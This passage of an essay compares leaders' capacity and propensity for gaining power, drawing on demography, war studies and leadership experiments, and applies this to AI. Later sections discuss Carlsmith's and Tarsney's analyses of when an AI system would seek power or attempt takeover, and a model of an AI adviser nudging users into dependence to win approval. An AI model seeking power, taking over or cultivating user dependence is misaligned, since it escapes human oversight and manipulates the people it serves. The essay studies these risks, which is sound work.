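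| | In the minor office | In the major office |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive leader (80%) | 8 | 80 |
| Restrained leader (5%) | 0.5 | 5 |

The aggressive leader gains 16 times as much as the restrained one in the same office, and either leader gains 10 times as much in the major office as in the minor one. In the original comparison, the aggressive leader gains 8 in the minor office and the restrained leader gains 5 in the major one, because her aggression and his larger office nearly cancel out. If they swap offices, she has both advantages and gains 160 times as much as he does.

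The table is based on the assumption that people keep their habits when they change office. This is doubtful because, as Tarsney argues, near-absolute power would tempt most agents that pursue goals.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compares AI systems with similar capabilities but different propensities, much like comparing two leaders in the same office, and finds that the propensities predictably affect how well the systems do their tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how to vary a single system's propensity with instructions that push it towards one of several levels from −3 to +3. The four propensities in the earlier benchmarks were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and a habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. None of these is power-seeking, but the same design could measure how much more power a given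 system gains when its instructions make it more ambitious.

### Splitting the difference

She gains 8 units and he gains 5, a difference of 3. Her greater propensity increases the difference, and her smaller capacity reduces it. One way to try to measure each effect is to start from his gain and change propensity and capacity one at a time until we reach hers.

If the leader changes first, the gain in the major office rises from 5 to 80. Moving to the minor office then reduces the gain to 8. In this order, propensity adds 75 and capacity subtracts 72.

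If we change the office first, the gain falls from 5 to 0.5, and changing the leader then raises it to 8. In this order, the difference in capacity lowers the gain by 4.5 and the difference in propensity raises it by 7.5.

Both routes add up to 3, but they differ tenfold on how much propensity contributed. The usual compromise is to average them, which gives +41.25 for propensity and −38.25 for capacity. The same figures come from multiplying the difference in each factor by the average of the other:

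propensity part = (0.80 − 0.05) × (10 + 100)/2 = 0.75 × 55 = +41.25

capacity part = (10 − 100) × (0.80 + 0.05)/2 = −90 × 0.425 = −38.25.

This is Kitagawa's decomposition. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published it in 1955, as Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) recount in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. She designed it to divide the gap between two populations' death rates into a part due to differences in age and a part due to differences in death rates at the same age. For example, a seaside town full of pensioners may have more deaths per thousand people than a younger mining town, even if the pensioners are healthier than miners of the same age.

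Medical researchers still use the method. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* (Bergeron-Boucher, Oeppen and colleagues, 2019) compared women in two Danish regions who were diagnosed with breast cancer between 2008 and 2010. Five-year survival was 4.14 percentage points lower in Zealand than in Central Denmark. About 27% of that gap came from Zealand's patients having more advanced cancer at diagnosis, and about 44% from lower survival among patients of the same age and stage. Separating these two parts is useful because earlier diagnosis could reduce the first and better treatment might reduce some of the second.

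Kitagawa designed her method for populations divided into groups, but Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues also apply the formula to a simple product. They treat a cancer patient's chance of survival as the general population's chance multiplied by a factor for the effect of cancer, and split differences between regions into a part due to each. A leader's gain is likewise the possible gain multiplied by the share taken.

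Averaging treats the two routes equally and leaves no remainder. In *The groupwise decomposition*, Paglino (2026) addresses a similar problem in measuring how groups of people contribute to a country's life expectancy, where a group's contribution can depend on whether it is added to the calculation before or after the others. Paglino proves that suitable averages over the possible orders always add up to the whole difference.

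Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which reports the combined effect of the two changes separately. Starting from the restrained leader in the major office, changing only the leader adds 75 and changing only the office subtracts 4.5. These sum to 70.5, but the actual difference is 3. The remaining −67.5 is the combined effect, which arises because most of what an aggressive leader could add in the major office isn't available in the minor one. The two-part version assigns half of it to propensity and half to capacity. It seems better to report the combined effect separately here, since it is more than twenty times the size of the actual difference.

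The figure of 41.25 is also easy to misread. Replacing the restrained leader with the aggressive one would add 7.5 units in the minor office and 75 in the major one, but 41.25 only in an imaginary office where a leader could gain up to 55. If we expressed 41.25 as a share of the difference between the two leaders, propensity would explain 1,375% of that difference.

The arithmetic also does not establish causes. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that decompositions in demography, economics and evolutionary biology all rest on the same rule for the change in a product. The rule only describes the change, and treating the parts as causes requires further assumptions. For the leaders, the main assumption is that the person in office could change without altering the opportunities. If the neighbours rearmed as soon as she took office in the major state, her possible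 gain there would be less than 100, and part of the 75 units would never appear.

Estimating the two factors from real data is a further problem. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, give the example of a jobs programme that helps people more in one city than in another. The difference could come from the participants or from the local labour market, and, as the title states, standard methods can attribute it to the wrong one.

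Comparing the gains as a ratio gives the same two factors whichever change is made first. Her gain is 1.6 times his because her propensity is 16 times his and her capacity is one-tenth of his (16/10 = 1.6). These factors are also the two sides of the break-even condition. The method fails if either leader gains nothing or loses power, but otherwise it is probably the clearer way to explain why she ranks first. Kitagawa's version is more useful when the answer is needed in units of power.

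### A small chance of a large gain

Up to this point both leaders have been predictable. Suppose instead that there is a 95% chance that the major leader takes only 2% of his possible gain, and a 5% chance that he takes 80%. His expected gain, meaning the average weighted by probability, is

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 80 = 1.9 + 4 = 5.9.

His expected gain is still below her certain gain of 8, and would exceed it only if his chance of gaining 80 units rose above 1 in 13. Yet he does have a 1 in 20 chance of gaining 80 units, eight times as much as the minor state could gain under any leader.

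| Chance of gaining at least | Minor leader | Major leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 100% | 100% |
| 8 units | 100% | 5% |
| 11 units | 0% | 5% |
| 80 units | 0% | 5% |

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, recommend describing risks with a table or curve of this kind. They object to defining risk as probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss. They prefer to list what could happen, how likely each event is and how much damage it would do. His average would also be 5.9 if he took 5.9% every time, but then nobody would need to plan for a gain of 80.

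The bottom of the table matters most for catastrophic risk. A weak agent can't bring about the kind of catastrophe Carlsmith describes, however hard it tries. If a catastrophe takes a gain of at least 50 units in one term, the minor leader has no chance of causing one and the major leader has a 1 in 20 chance. Ranking the two by expected gain would therefore misdirect attention, because it puts the minor leader first.

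It could also lead to the wrong precautions. If he took nothing in the likely case, instead of 2%, his expected gain would fall by almost a third, from 5.9 to 4, but the chance of catastrophe would still be 5%. If a parliament could stop any leader from gaining more than 40 units, the catastrophe would be impossible, even under the aggressive leader. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to judge a leader's character correctly, which is a considerable advantage when the event they would have to predict has only a 5% chance of happening.

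A defender of averages could reply that the mistake is treating units of power as units of harm. If harm grows with the square of the gain, her score is 8² = 64, while his is 0.95 × 2² + 0.05 × 80² = 323.8, so the average now ranks him first. This is a fair reply, but it requires choosing a scale of harm, and people disagree about that most when the harm is extreme. SATW, a Swiss academy of engineering sciences, notes that many people consider it inappropriate to simply multiply frequency by consequence when the possible damage is very large, as is common in the nuclear sector. People who disagree about the scale can still work from the same table of chances.

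The 5% could be either a probability or a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish the two: a probability expresses how confident someone is, and a frequency is how often something happens over repeated trials. If the 5% expresses doubt about a fixed character, one term in which he takes 2% shows that he is the restrained type, and his neighbours can stop worrying. If it is a frequency, he has a 5% chance of turning aggressive in any term, and a quiet term is no evidence about the next one. Over ten terms, the chance of at least one aggressive term is then about 40%. Both kinds of uncertainty can apply to an AI system, because its developers may be unsure of its general tendencies and its behaviour can also vary from one run to the next.

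The minor leader can still do harm. If her gains come at her neighbours' expense, they are certain to lose 8 units, even though she can't threaten the rest of the world. Her limit of 10 units also applies only to the first term. If her state can always gain up to as much as it already holds, and she keeps taking 80% of that maximum, she will gain about 84 units in her fifth term.

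## How the study of states separates capability from intention

Political scientists who study war use other names for the same two quantities when they compare real states. They call capacity "capability", and they use "intentions" to mean roughly a state's propensity together with the particular aims behind it. They disagree about whether a prudent government should take intentions into account at all.

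### An index of capability

The most common measure of capability is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It comes from the Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer founded in the 1960s to collect data on the causes of war. The project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022. Williams reports in *The Balance of Power and War* that a search for "CINC score" in work since 2000 returns 1,200 results, and finds it hard to name a study of conflict that doesn't use the measure.

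Singer (1988), in *Reconstructing the Correlates of War Dataset on Material Capabilities of States, 1816–1985*, describes three kinds of capability, with two indicators for each. Military capability consists of personnel and spending, industrial capability of energy consumption and iron and steel production, and demographic capability of total and urban population. A state's score is the average of its shares of the six world totals:

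CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6.

With invented shares, the two leaders' states might look like this:

| Indicator | Minor state's share | Major state's share |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 1.0% | 20% |
| Military personnel | 3.0% | 8% |
| Energy consumption | 0.6% | 14% |
| Iron and steel | 0.4% | 10% |
| Urban population | 0.6% | 5% |
| Total population | 0.4% | 3% |
| CINC | 0.01 | 0.10 |

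A score of 1 would mean that one state had all the world's soldiers, steel and people. The highest score on record is that of the United States in 1945, according to the *cow_nmc* manual page for peacesciencer, a software package that supplies the data.

Because every indicator has equal weight, a small country can raise its score considerably by building a large army. If the minor state's share of the world's soldiers doubled to 6%, its score would rise by half, to 0.015. Iraq was an extreme case when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It had 53 troops for every 1,000 people, the highest ratio in the world (Los Angeles Times, 1991), or roughly 950,000 troops in a population of about 18 million. The United States had about two million troops and 250 million people. Its share of world population was about 14 times Iraq's (4.7% against 0.3%), but its share of military personnel was only about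 twice as large. Iraq was much further behind in steel and energy, and the four industrial and demographic indicators make up two-thirds of the index.

The scores also depend on uneven data. Correlates of War once corrected a typing error that gave Russia 15,200 units of military personnel in 2000 instead of 1,004. The correction lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Our World in Data's *National Material Capabilities* explains that the compilers tried to count troops as of 1 January, so Iraq's figure for 1990 was meant to reflect its forces seven months before it invaded Kuwait.

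CINC also ignores distance, although a neighbour's army is usually more worrying than an equal army on another continent. Rhamey, in *ROW Codebook*, adjusts a power score between 0 and 1 with the formula

adjusted power = power^log(d/500 + 10 − e),

where d is the distance in miles between two capitals, 500 is the number of miles a state can cover in a day, and e is about 2.718. With a base-10 logarithm, a major power that scores 0.10 has an adjusted score of 0.052 at 6,000 miles. A minor power that scores 0.01 has an adjusted score of 0.016 at 350 miles. The major power's advantage has fallen from ten times to about three.

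These refinements improve the measure of capacity but still leave out propensity. The same is true of rival indices from the University of Denver's Korbel School, which treat power as a state's potential to achieve the outcomes it wants.

### Capability multiplied by intent

Singer had proposed a hybrid measure several years before he began work on the index. In *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958), he wrote it as

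perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent.

If capability is the most a leader could gain and intent is the share the leader will take, their product is the measure that put the minor leader ahead by 8 to 5. But capability and intent are estimates, so two governments with different information can perceive different threats from the same state, and both can be wrong.

Singer multiplies capability by intention, so the threat is zero if either factor is zero. A neighbour that wants to conquer you but has no means of doing so poses no threat, and neither does a superpower that would never harm you. If Singer had added the two factors, the superpower would look threatening because of its size alone, and the neighbour because of its hostility alone.

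An estimate of exactly zero intent is hard to defend, though, and by the break-even condition even a very low estimate can matter if the state is strong enough. Multiplying the two factors also assumes that they change independently, but governments often read a military build-up as a sign of hostility. If a state doubles its army and its neighbour therefore raises its estimate of the state's intent from 0.2 to 0.3, the threat the neighbour perceives triples. If the neighbour then arms in response, the first state may reason the same way.

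Older mathematical models of arms races tracked only weapons. In *Mathematical Modeling of the Effects of "Capability" and "Intent"*, Saperstein (1994) notes that these models usually could not represent the change from peaceful competition to war, and that newer ones also include how friendly or hostile states are to each other.

The 1990 crisis shows how a low estimate of intent can cancel a high estimate of capability. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, wrote during the crisis that Saddam Hussein respected American military power but doubted that the United States had the will to fight Iraq. By Singer's formula, he could see little threat from a country he knew was much stronger than his own. Robert Jervis similarly argues in *Deterrence and Perception* that a threat deters to the extent that the other side believes the harm would be serious and likely to follow, and that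 the likelihood is generally harder to judge.

### Alliances against the more threatening state

Traditional balance-of-power theory predicts that states will ally against the strongest state, before it can dominate them. Stephen Walt proposed a different theory in a 1985 article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, and developed it in a 1987 book. As Walt, in *The origins of alliances*, argues from a study of the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, states ally against threats. He names four sources of threat:

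- Aggregate power is a state's total resources, such as its population, industry and armed forces.
- Proximity matters because states can usually project power more easily over short distances.
- Offensive power is the ability to threaten another state's territory or independence at an acceptable cost.
- Aggressive intentions are the aims that other states believe it to have.

Only aggressive intentions concern propensity. The rest of the list describes capacity in more detail than a single total can. For example, a large army of border guards and a smaller army with tanks and bombers may cost the same but alarm a neighbour to very different degrees.

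Walt gives no formula for combining the sources of threat and holds that nobody can say in advance which will matter most in a given case. This avoids arbitrary weights, but it leaves the theory without a firm prediction when different sources suggest that different states are the greatest threat. The reasoning also becomes circular if an analyst infers that a country was threatening because states allied against it, then uses that threat to explain the alliance. Avoiding this requires evidence of what governments feared that doesn't come from the alliance itself.

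The Cold War is Walt's best-known example. The United States and its allies had much more wealth and industry than the Soviet Union and its allies, yet the countries of Western Europe sided with the United States. If states balanced against total power alone, at least some of those countries would have sided with the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union was also closer to them and had large land forces, so this case doesn't show how much its apparent intentions mattered.

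Libya under Muammar Gaddafi is a better test. It had only about four million people in the mid-1980s, but its conduct led Egypt, Sudan, Chad, Israel, France and the United States to coordinate against it, as Walt pointed out in his 1985 article. Neither Libya's size nor its location can explain why the United States took part. Gaddafi is perhaps the nearest real counterpart to the expansionist leader, and stronger states reacted to what he seemed likely to do.

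The coalition against Iraq shows something similar. Saudi Arabia had lived for years beside an Iraqi army that the Middle East Policy Council, another American think tank, describes as by far the dominant one in the Gulf. It accepted a large American force on its soil only after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Egypt and Syria also joined the coalition, siding with a state far stronger than Iraq. The invasion had changed how Iraq's neighbours saw its intentions, though Iraq's location was the same. The comparison is imperfect, since the conquest of Kuwait also gave Iraq oil and a longer border with Saudi Arabia.

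### Why some would judge by capability alone

John Mearsheimer defends the opposite approach in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He starts from the premise that no authority above states can rescue one of them from attack. Every great power has some ability to hurt the others, and none can be certain that the others won't use it. Leaders' intentions can't be observed the way soldiers and ships can, and even a correct reading of them may soon be out of date, because a friendly government can fall or change its mind. A state that wants to survive should therefore pay attention to what others could do and try to be strong itself.

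In Singer's formula, this amounts to entering the same high value of intent for every state. The major leader then outranks the minor one by ten to one, and his record of restraint makes no difference. Mearsheimer also takes geography into account, because he thinks armies have great difficulty attacking across an ocean, so his approach is more than a ranking by CINC.

Intentions can be hard to establish even with hindsight. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) argues that Saddam invaded to break up what he believed was a US-led conspiracy to weaken Iraq ahead of an Israeli attack. He thought Kuwait's royal family was part of it. Kuwait had been producing more oil than its quota allowed, which hurt Iraq's economy. Many people have seen the invasion as a grab for oil, but on this reading the oil was a means of defeating the plot. If historians are still revising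 their accounts of his motives three decades later, his neighbours could hardly have been sure of them in July 1990.

The two accounts would also have called for different precautions, since warnings might deter a greedy leader but could confirm the fears of one who already believed in a plot. Counting Iraq's tanks would not have helped anyone choose between these precautions, although it would have shown how much damage could follow from a bad choice.

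Walt counts intentions mainly because states respond to them, so a theory that leaves them out will predict the wrong alliances. Ignoring them can also be dangerous. In the 1930s, the United States had a much larger economy than Germany, so a British government that judged by economic strength alone would have feared the United States more than Germany. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how governments assess their adversaries, suggests that the twentieth century might have looked very different if British leaders had understood the scope of Nazi Germany's intentions.

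That example supports both sides, because the British government tried to read Hitler's intentions and for years got them wrong. The better approach probably depends on how far ahead a government is planning. Intentions are useful for deciding which border to defend this winter. But a fleet takes decades to build and replace, and the leaders who might use it will change several times in that period, so planning against capability makes more sense.

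### When a strong state doesn't get its way

A U.S. Department of Defense study examines why Saddam was not deterred from invading Kuwait, and whether much stronger powers can usually deter weaker ones. One possible answer is that the United States had enough power but failed to use it.

David Baldwin warned against relying on this kind of answer in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). When a state with great resources fails to get its way, observers often say that it lacked the skill or the will to turn its resources into influence. This can be true, but observers can say it after any failure, so they never test their belief that the state was powerful. Baldwin argued instead that resources are useful for particular purposes. Nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack but be almost worthless for persuading a small country to change its trade policy. A state that fails to persuade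 the small country may have lacked the relevant power rather than failed to use it.

His warning applies to the restrained leader, who took 5 of a possible 100 units. If an analyst reached 100 by counting missiles that the leader could never use for conquest, and only 6.25 units were really open to him, then he took 80% of what he could, the same share as the aggressive leader. Overestimating a leader's capacity therefore makes him look more restrained than he is.

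In 1990 there was good reason to think that the United States had usable power. Saddam seems to have doubted its will more than its strength, and early in 1991 the coalition drove his army out of Kuwait. An explanation based on unused power is much harder to justify when the strong state never succeeds at the task.

### How often strong states start conflicts

Comparing the two leaders would matter little in practice if great powers were rarely restrained. Stuart Bremer, who worked with Singer, used the capability index in 1980 to study how strength relates to war. Chiba, Martinez Machain and Reed (2014) summarize the research on this question in *Major Powers and Militarized Conflict*, reporting that states that rank higher on capability take part in and start more wars.

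Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) compared all pairs of states between 1816 and 1965. Considered together, six conditions were important for war, in descending order: the two states being neighbours, the absence of an alliance, the absence of an advanced economy, the absence of democracy, the absence of overwhelming superiority on one side, and the presence of a major power. Bremer found less war between very unequal states, but this doesn't prove that the stronger ones were restrained. A weak state may give way before any fighting begins, so the strong state gains without appearing in the war statistics.

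Chiba and colleagues later studied which states start militarized disputes, a category that includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Their data have one observation per state per year from 1870 to 2001 and leave out states that joined a dispute already under way. Major powers started at least one dispute in 47.8% of years and minor powers in 12.1%.

To explain the gap, they use a model of bargaining. One state demands a share of something that another state also wants, without knowing how costly the other would find a fight. If fighting is cheap for the first state, it demands more, and the other is more likely to refuse. When the other state's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of conflict is

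½ × (1 − zc),

where c is the first state's material cost of fighting and z is the weight it gives to that cost. A low c reflects capacity, while a low z is closer to propensity. With invented values of c = 0.8 for a minor power and 0.2 for a major one, and z = 1 for both, the chances are 10% and 40%. If the major power gives the cost only a fifth of that weight, its chance rises to 48%.

The real data showed a similar pattern. Chiba and colleagues estimated how minor powers respond to their capability, trade, alliances, level of democracy and years since they last started a dispute. They applied those responses to the major powers' circumstances, which gave a predicted rate of 40.7%. On this calculation, circumstances account for 80.3% of the gap between major and minor powers (95% confidence interval 61.4% to 98.9%), and different behaviour in the same circumstances accounts for the other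 19.7%.

This method is related to Kitagawa's decomposition, and its results also depend on the order of the changes. In the invented example, changing the costs first leaves only 8 of the 38 points for the weight that a state gives to them. Changing the weight first would raise the minor power's chance from 10% to 42%, so the weight would account for 32 points. As a check, Chiba and colleagues used responses estimated from all states together and attributed 89% of the gap to circumstances. But minor powers make up more than nine-tenths of those observations, so the check nearly repeats the original order.

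The number of years since a state last started a dispute accounts for 30.9% of the gap. This is treated as a circumstance, but it is also partly a record of behaviour, because a state that started a dispute recently may simply be an aggressive one. Capability itself accounts for 35.8%, and capability, trade, alliances and democracy together account for about half. Capacity therefore matters a great deal, but 80% is probably too high an estimate of its share.

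This evidence doesn't settle how restrained major powers are relative to their opportunities. A great power can threaten states all over the world, while many small states can reach only their neighbours. Suppose a major power has 40 possible targets, a minor power has 5, and each target carries an equal and independent risk. The rates above then imply that the major power starts a dispute with any given target in about 1.6% of years, compared with about 2.5% for the minor power. At those rates, the major power is less aggressive per target whenever it has more than about five times as many targets, which resembles the break-even condition for the two leaders. Measured this way, fairly restrained major powers could be quite common, even though major powers start far more disputes. Major powers that take almost none of their opportunities are probably much rarer.

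Starting a war is also a poor predictor of how much power a state will gain. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states that started large wars between 1815 and 1991 won 55% of them, but 43% of those since 1900 and 33% of the 23 since 1945. An expansionist leader may therefore take every chance to expand and end up with less power than she started with. Seven months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Los Angeles Times described the Iraqi army as in ruins.

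## How resources change the tendency to seek power

In the hypothetical exchange of offices, each leader kept the same habits. A leader who took 5% of the possible gain in the minor state also took 5% in the major one, so ten times the capacity brought ten times the gain. Real leaders' habits may change with their office. The leader of a small state might take only 5% because her neighbours would crush any bolder attempt. If she would take 60% in the major office, she would gain 60 units there, instead of the 5 expected if her habits stayed the same.

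An agent's gain is p(G) × G, where G is its capacity, the most it could gain, and p(G) is the share of G it takes. If p rises with G, the gain grows faster than capacity, but if p falls, perhaps because a rich agent already has most of what it wants, the gain grows more slowly or even shrinks. Either can happen without a change in the agent's underlying desires.

### When seeking power pays

Carlsmith's six-premise argument relied on power being useful for many objectives. He later wrote that he had left this idea too vague in some of his work. An AI system may have some reason to seek power and a stronger reason not to. In a more recent essay, he sets out the conditions under which a system would try to gain power.

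To seek power, an AI system has to make plans and carry them out, and consider plans for gaining power in ways its designers did not intend. It also has to care about results far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help. Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet or nearly meet these conditions, because a good automated employee would need most of the same abilities. He is less sure that such a system would prefer seeking power to its best alternative.

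The system's choice between the two depends on its chance of success and on four attitudes:

- Satisfaction is how good it finds the alternative.
- Ambition is how much it values the power it would have after succeeding.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false identity. She would have to lie to carry out the theft, and the police might catch her if it went wrong.

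He gives no formula, but a simple one captures most of the idea. She steals if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S,

where p is her chance of success, A her ambition, I her inhibition, F her failure aversion and S her satisfaction with her present life. Suppose that A is 40, I is 5, F is 30 and S is 20. At even odds, stealing is worth 0.5 × 35 − 0.5 × 30 = 2.5 to her, far less than the 20 she gets from staying honest. She would steal only if her chance of success rose above 77%.

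A colleague has the same attitudes except that he finds lying and stealing much harder, so his I is 25. Even certain success would be worth only 15 to him, so he would never steal. At even odds neither employee steals, so their records look the same. If a flaw in the payment system raises the odds to 90%, she steals but he still doesn't.

A weak agent's good behaviour is poor evidence of how it would behave with more resources. Observers learn more when an agent could easily have gained power and still held back.

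More resources can weaken the other restraints too. Carlsmith considers an AI system so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. It would have little reason to fear failure. Its inhibitions would also matter less, because it could look for a method that didn't violate them. If each method has an independent 90% chance of violating an inhibition, a system with only one method has a 10% chance of finding it acceptable. With 50 methods, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 99.5%. The decision then depends on whether the system prefers control to its best alternative, and even a mild preference would be enough.

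But some scruples rule out every method of taking control. A system that objects to taking control of people is no more likely to do it with 50 methods available than with one. An objection to takeover itself therefore protects better against a very capable system than an objection to particular means, such as lying.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that, if progress were very fast, the first AI system far more capable than humans would have an overwhelming advantage. He doesn't take this for granted, because by then people would have other systems nearly as capable, which they could use to guard against the first. If the system lacked an overwhelming advantage, anyone arguing that it would attempt a takeover would have to consider its chance of success, the downsides of trying and its alternatives.

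### The pull of near-absolute power

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion more formally. He imagines an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that chooses whatever gives the best average result by its own values, and an observer who knows nothing about those values. Like Turner and colleagues, he treats every shuffling of those values among the outcomes as equally likely. Each position offers the agent a set of lotteries, or gambles with known odds. Tarsney defines four ways position A can give more power than position B.

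| A gives more power than B if | An agent with unknown goals |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery in B, and more | is more likely to choose A |
| A's lotteries surround B's on every side | almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and more | is at least as likely to choose A |
| A's lotteries surround a relabelled copy of B's | is more likely to choose A |

A's lotteries surround B's if an agent in A could take any lottery available in B and shift a little probability from any possible outcome to any other. More money might have this effect if it improved the agent's chances at whatever it tried to do. An agent would take at least a small risk to gain this kind of power. The relabelled versions treat power over different things as equal, so a state that can decide who governs its northern neighbour is as powerful as one that can decide who governs its southern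 neighbour.

Many real options are unranked on all four definitions. Tarsney's proof that some pairs must go unranked uses an example that can be illustrated with ten outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A "push" lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving each of the others at 8.3%.

An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster prefers the veto, while an agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the push. Similarly, a leader who fears only invasion might want strong fortifications, while one who wants only to recover a lost province would want a mobile army. Nobody can say which option offers more power, in a sense that predicts the leader's choice, without knowing something about the leader's goals.

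Near-absolute power makes this disagreement much less important. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of bringing about whichever of ten outcomes it chooses, with the remaining 5% spread evenly over the other nine. If the best outcomes are worth 1 and the worst 0, the agents' expected results are as follows.

| | Veto | Push | Near-absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent avoiding one outcome | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
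| Agent seeking one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The agent that wants one outcome gains a great deal from near-absolute power. Even if a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it would give up the push to try for that power whenever its chance of success exceeded 26%. The agent that wants to avoid one outcome has no reason to try if it already has the veto. If it has only the push, it would try only if its chance of success exceeded 92%.

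These cases match Tarsney's two exceptions. He argues that near-absolute power will tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has very large downsides. In Carlsmith's terms, the first exception is high satisfaction, and the second is mostly high inhibition or failure aversion.

Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power may predict little about AI systems in a world like ours, where even the strongest actors can't hope to control everything. The same applies to the great power's leader, who could double his state's power but would still face rivals. But an agent's behaviour could change abruptly if it went from being strong to being dominant, and its earlier record might not predict the change.

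The analysis leaves out agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. Tarsney suggests that an observer who knows nothing about an agent should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Thorstad's objection to shuffled goals applies here too, since developers can try to train the dislike into a system. Tarsney takes no view on how well that will work. He also leaves for future research how likely an agent would be to seek power when the chance of success is small and the consequences of failure are serious, which is the question that matters most for a cautious agent.

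### People who receive more power

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested whether power changes how people treat others. They recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university and randomly appointed 162 of them as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about real money. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could give up 10 points to add 20 to each follower's pay, or take 50 extra points, which reduced the followers' combined pay by 60.

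Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and reduced their followers' total by 180. The researchers counted either way of taking extra as corrupt, because it enriched the leader and left the group with less overall.

An estimated 39% of leaders with one follower and three options took extra. The figure was 61% with more followers, 59% with a fourth option, and 78% with both.

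In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) reused this design and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. Leaders again made more self-interested choices when they had four options than when they had three, but having more followers had no clear direct effect on their choices.

| Followers and options | Took extra, Bendahan and colleagues | Took extra, Giurge and colleagues | Random choice |
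|---|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% | 33% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% | 33% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% | 50% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% | 50% |

Both experiments kept the followers' total loss the same, so when a leader took 50 extra points, a single follower lost 60 points but three followers lost only 20 each. Leaders may find a small loss to each of three people easier to justify than a large loss to one. The first experiment's result for followers could therefore reflect this smaller individual harm as much as the leader's greater power. In the second experiment, leaders answered questions about moral dilemmas before they chose, which might have made them more careful.

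The effect of the fourth option is also less certain than it looks. A leader choosing at random would take extra a third of the time with three options and half the time with four. In the first experiment, leaders with one follower took extra about 1.2 times as often as random choice would predict, both with three options and with four, so the rise was no greater than random choice would produce. In the second, the ratio rose from 0.7 to 1.1, but the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included leaders from sessions too small to guarantee anonymity.

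Bendahan and colleagues also followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before the students learned their roles, they said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% favoured taking extra, and all the students saw this result. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds they also received the fourth option.

Many leaders then broke the rule they had endorsed. Among those who had not favoured taking extra, 47% of the leaders whose power stayed low never took extra in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power increased. The estimated chance that a leader with growing power would take extra in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25%, then to 39%. For the other leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

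Leaders who scored as honest on a personality test were less likely to take extra at first, but their honesty did not noticeably reduce the effect of added power. The effect was present in leaders with low testosterone and more than twice as large in those with high testosterone.

Other research suggests that power amplifies what people already care about. According to Bendahan and colleagues, DeCelles, DeRue, Margolis and Ceranic (2012) found that people with a low moral identity, whose self-image depends little on being moral, were more likely to act in their own interest when they had power. Giurge and colleagues cite evidence that power can make people who are naturally concerned about others even more concerned. PsyPost (2018) describes a study by Mead, Baumeister and colleagues in which power increased the socially harmful side of narcissism among people with high testosterone.

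These results fit a mixture of the two explanations. Power seems to have made the average leader in Bendahan's experiments more selfish, though how much varied from person to person. Yet about a fifth of the leaders whose power grew never took extra in the later rounds. The findings on testosterone and moral identity concern different traits, and neither shows that power amplifies dispositions in general.

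The results are only a loose guide to AI systems. The leaders could take money but could not use their position to gain more power, so the experiments measured selfishness rather than power-seeking. In Carlsmith's terms, the experiments changed the pay-off and perhaps the leaders' inhibitions. They did not test what happens when a cautious agent's odds of success improve, because the leaders had no chance of failing. AI systems also have no testosterone, and researchers would have to test whether these systems share any human reactions to power.

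Random appointment also removes a problem that will be common in practice. If developers give more access to AI systems with clean records, they may promote systems that behaved well only because an attempt to seek power would have failed. But developers can run identical copies of a system with different levels of access, which nobody can do with a human leader. *PropensityBench* offers one way to do this by giving models simulated versions of abilities they lack.

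### Influence that grows with use

So far, an agent's capacity has come from outside, as when an experimenter adds followers. An agent can also build capacity through its own choices. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI adviser that can only talk. A person can come to depend on such an adviser despite always being free to ignore it. For example, someone who finds its driving directions reliable may stop checking them, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

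In the model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next according to

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is how fast reliance fades and η is how much the latest message increases it. The adviser earns approval from the person, and a person who relies on it more approves more. In each round it can either give its most helpful answer, with η at 0, or send a slightly less useful message that encourages dependence.

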